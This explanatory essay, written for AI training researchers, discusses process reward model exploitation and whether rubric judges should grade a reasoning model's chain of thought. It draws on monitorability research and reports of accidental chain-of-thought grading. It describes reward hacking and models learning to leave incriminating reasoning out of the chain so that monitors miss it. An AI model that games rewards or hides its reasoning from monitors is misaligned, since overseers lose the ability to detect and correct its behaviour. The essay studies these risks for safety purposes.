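Within a round, the policy could still exploit the process reward model (PRM). With a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, the success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while the process reward kept rising. In another run with the same amount of data, the success rate dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering.

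Too little data makes the labels noisy. If an action leads to success 65% of the time and four rollouts contain it, the estimated success rate has a standard error of 0.24. With 28 rollouts, the standard error falls to 0.09. The policy can gain reward by favouring actions that the PRM overrates by chance, and noisier labels lead to more of these errors.

Choudhury also trained PRMs on 70,000 rollouts to investigate this, but the paper doesn't plot process reward and success for the larger dataset, so it doesn't show that more data prevented the exploitation. The best related evidence comes from a run that kept the 10,000 rollouts but mixed in a second estimate, which measured how much each action improved on a reference policy's expected result. That estimate used 70,000 rollouts from the reference policy. The success rate rose steadily over 700 training steps to 82%. More data probably helped,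 but the reference policy, which already succeeded 65% of the time, may have helped too.

Retraining the PRM on new rollouts is better supported, since success rates levelled off within each round and rose again after the PRM was updated. Detecting exploitation was harder. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data to detect when the policy had started exploiting the PRM, but all their scores kept rising. PRMs trained on similar rollouts can make the same errors, so it is still necessary to measure how many held-out tasks the agent completes.

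## Whether to grade the chain of thought

So far, "reasoning" has meant whatever the policy writes before its final answer. In reasoning models, this includes the chain of thought, where the model tries approaches, checks results and abandons mistakes, and the solution it then shows the user. A judge can read either text or both. The choice affects accuracy, and it also matters because developers read the chain of thought to find out whether a model is misbehaving.

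In its chain of thought for the earlier equation, √(x + 6) = x, a model might try small integers, notice that 3 works, and only then look for a derivation. Its visible solution squares both sides, solves the quadratic and rejects x = −2. A judge that reads only the solution would give it full marks, but a judge that reads the chain might give it 0, since the rubric's lowest grade covers reaching 3 by guessing. Full marks are right if the aim is a correct proof, because starting with a guess doesn't make a proof less valid, but there is some reason to penalize the guess if the aim is a method that works on the next problem.

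### What the judges in the rubric studies read

Most of the evidence for rubric rewards comes from models that wrote only one text:

| Study | Models trained | Text the judge scored |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in non-thinking mode | The visible response, divided by step headings |
| Tan and colleagues | Four Qwen base models and SmolLM3-3B | The whole response |
| Mang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | The solution |
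| Sheng and colleagues | Several sizes, including 7 billion parameters | The chain of thought, meaning the text before the final answer |

Models in non-thinking mode skip the chain of thought, and base models haven't been trained to write one separately. In the PAPO and SRaR runs, the visible solution was therefore also the working text, and graders scored both at once. The gains from those runs don't show which text to grade when a reasoning model writes the two separately, or whether grading only the final write-up would stabilize training.

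Sheng and colleagues at ByteDance deliberately reward the chain of thought. They give a right answer +1 and a wrong one −1, then add a score between 0 and 1 for the chain. A right answer therefore totals at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so a high chain score can't lift a failed attempt above a successful one. Among attempts with the same outcome, though, the chain score determines which ones training reinforces.

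### The case for grading the chain

A reasoning model does most of its reasoning in the chain of thought, so most of its mistakes occur there. A judge that reads the chain can mark down an invalid step that happened to lead to the right answer, even if the model left that step out of its solution.

Grading the chain of thought could also make it easier for people to check. Lightman and colleagues similarly argue that process supervision rewards reasoning that people have endorsed.

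A chain of thought isn't meant to be a proof, so a rubric written for finished solutions may penalize trying a false conjecture and discarding it, which is often good mathematics. One of the self-written criteria in Sheng and colleagues' work rewards a chain for avoiding "tangential explorations". This may well save tokens, but a policy trained on it could also stop exploring on problems that require it.

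### The case against

The main objection to grading the chain of thought comes from research on monitoring, in which an automated system reads the chain and flags suspicious behaviour. Developers can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or review it. Korbak and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers train a model's outputs to look acceptable, which discourages outputs that reveal an intention to misbehave. The chain of thought may still reveal that intention if training does not directly reward the chain. Korbak and colleagues don't claim that the chain is a complete record of the model's reasoning, and they say that monitoring is no panacea.

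In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o check a much stronger model for reward hacking by reading its chains of thought during a training run on coding tasks. GPT-4o did much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. The weaker model could supervise the stronger one because the stronger one often wrote down what it was doing.

That advantage may disappear if the monitor's output becomes part of the reward. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites Baker and colleagues for the finding that such training can reinforce policies that still misbehave but go undetected. A monitor that works well early in training may therefore miss reward hacking later.

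A rubric judge checks for invalid steps, while a misbehaviour monitor checks for bad intentions, so the finding doesn't automatically transfer. But the incentive is similar. If admitting a guess in the chain lowers the score, the policy can raise its score either by not guessing or by leaving out the admission. The judge can't tell these apart from the text, and omitting a sentence is probably easier to learn than solving the problem properly.

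In the second case, the chain looks more rigorous but becomes less informative. A rising rubric score would then be misleading, and held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem because the answers could be just as good as before.

### What developers say they do

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of its guidelines is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI presents the guidelines as initial best practices that it expects to revise, so they don't prove that every past run followed them.

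Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders could see chains of thought during part of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories. OpenAI found these cases with an automated system it had built to detect them.

Anthropic has accidentally exposed chains of thought to the reward function more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that one technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training.

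Grading the chain of thought also matters to outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. One is that the developer would detect a model's reasoning about subverting its developers. That claim is harder to defend if training has rewarded chains of thought that look acceptable.

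### How much the accidents reveal

OpenAI concluded that its accidental grading of the chain of thought probably had no substantial effect on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict behavior such as deception or cheating from what a model writes and does. Redwood Research mostly agrees. Letting the graders see the chain had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training. Redwood's reviewer says this removed about 80% of the concern the news had caused.

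The remaining concern is rare behaviour. Suppose a model mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes it only in those cases. If 1.5% of all trajectories are affected, that is 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Training might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal while barely changing a general monitorability score. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this kind.

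These incidents are poor evidence that deliberately grading the chain of thought with a rubric would be safe. The accidental pressure was weak because the graders mostly ignored the chain, whereas in a rubric run it would determine the score.

The amount of text involved might be similar too. Redwood's reviewer guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training involved about ten trillion tokens, of which 1.5% were exposed. OpenAI's tests could have missed a change in 1% of the grader's verdicts, so by this estimate the accident fully affected the equivalent of at most 1.5 billion tokens. A run like Tan and colleagues' generates about 1.1 million solutions, or about 5 billion tokens if each solution is 4,600 tokens long, the length PAPO's solutions reached late in training. An academic-sized run that graded chains of thought could therefore apply as much direct pressure as the upper limit for the accident,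 and to a much smaller model. This comparison is very rough, but it is enough to show that the accidents can't be treated as reassurance.

### Grading neither text

The cautious option is to keep the outcome reward and use remedies that don't need a judge, such as harder problems or dynamic sampling. This doesn't penalize correct answers reached through unsound reasoning, but it avoids putting direct pressure on how the reasoning looks.

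OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported in December 2025 that reinforcement learning at then-frontier scale did not appear to meaningfully degrade monitorability. It also found that models that think longer tend to be easier to monitor. However, an average can hide losses, especially on tasks where the model can succeed with less written reasoning and learns to shorten it.

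Outcome training does not reliably make the chain of thought easier to monitor either. Earlier work found that monitorability sometimes rises early in training on checkable answers, even when it is not rewarded. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, show that this rise depends heavily on the training data, particularly on how diverse it is and whether it includes instruction-following tasks. Models that reasoned better were not necessarily more transparent. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the written reasoning. A model can therefore score higher on monitorability even if its chain of thought contributes little to its answer.

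### Grading only the visible solution

Grading only the final solution looks like the best place to start for most teams training a reasoning model. The judge receives the problem, the rubric and the solution, but not the chain of thought. It can still reject a solution that assumes what it should prove, and the user gets a solution that is easier to check. The judge also has much less to read, because a chain can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

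The reward still affects the chain of thought when the judge can't see it, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, including the tokens in the chain. If the judge gives higher scores to a certain kind of solution, training also reinforces whatever chains tend to precede it.

A team could limit this by applying the rubric's advantage only to the solution's tokens, much as SRaR applies a step's score only to that step. In the earlier PAPO example, the chains behind all five right answers would then get the same advantage, and the rubric would raise or lower only the advantage of the write-ups. But the rubric would then train the model to write better solutions without directly training it to think better, and much of PAPO's gain might disappear.

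Hiding the chain of thought from graders wouldn't fully separate it from the output, because the same network writes both. Redwood Research notes that reinforcement learning on outputs has been observed to change the chain of thought as well. Its reviewer thinks that either this spillover or training new models on the outputs of earlier ones could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. If so, hiding the chain from graders is worthwhile but not sufficient.

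Teams also need to check that the rule is being followed, as the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show. A team can search the judge's logged prompts for text from the chain. If it suspects a leak, it can score the same responses with and without the chain, then divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the reward. Redwood's reviewer suggests this measure. An average change of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives 0.2, which would be a strong influence. A value near zero is better, but the GPT-5.4 case is a reminder that a small effect can add up over a very long run.

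### Grading both texts

Sheng and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding the chain of thought can improve accuracy in mathematics. That is a good reason to study it, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the chain still reveals what drives the answer. If the chain becomes less revealing, this may not matter for a small model that nobody will deploy, but developers who rely on monitoring could lose a safeguard while gaining only a few points on a benchmark.

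Training that rewards the chain of thought can reward disclosure instead of polish. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) does this with GRPO. It adds material to the prompt that may influence the answer, then uses a frozen language model to make two judgements. One call checks whether the answer went the expected way, without seeing the chain. The other reads only the chain and checks whether it openly gives the added material as a reason and commits to that outcome. This targets the right property, but the policy still trains on one monitor's verdicts and could learn that monitor's weaknesses.

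Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward that needs no monitor. It favours chains of thought that are informative about the model's own output, in the sense of mutual information:

I(Z; O | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output, and H the uncertainty in bits. If a model refuses a request half the time, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether it will refuse. Reading the chain removes that whole bit if the chain always makes the decision clear, and none of it if the chain reads the same either way.

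They tested this on three models whose chains had become less monitorable, one through compressed reasoning, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three, which suggests that some of the damage is repairable. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose chains had not been degraded.

The measure has a gap, since a chain that states the answer without giving a real reason for it is still informative about the output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee that the model won't learn to conceal its reasoning selectively. Leaving the monitor out of the reward helps only by removing the incentive to evade a particular monitor.

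GRAFT, a method from Hu and colleagues, confines what the model learns from detected reward hacks to a separate set of parameters instead of penalizing the hacks. The researchers delete these parameters after training. This prevented reward hacks, including some that the monitors couldn't detect, but only in small models with simple monitors. The method might also suit unsound reasoning, since the policy would gain less from hiding a flaw.

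A direct test of the three options would train the same reasoning model three times, applying the same rubric to neither the chain of thought nor the solution, to the solution only, or to both, and then compare monitorability and accuracy. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability evaluations that could be used for this test, and it reports results for its own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company measures monitorability both during training and before deployment. A team training a reasoning model with a rubric reward could measure monitorability at each checkpoint and stop if it falls while the rubric score rises.
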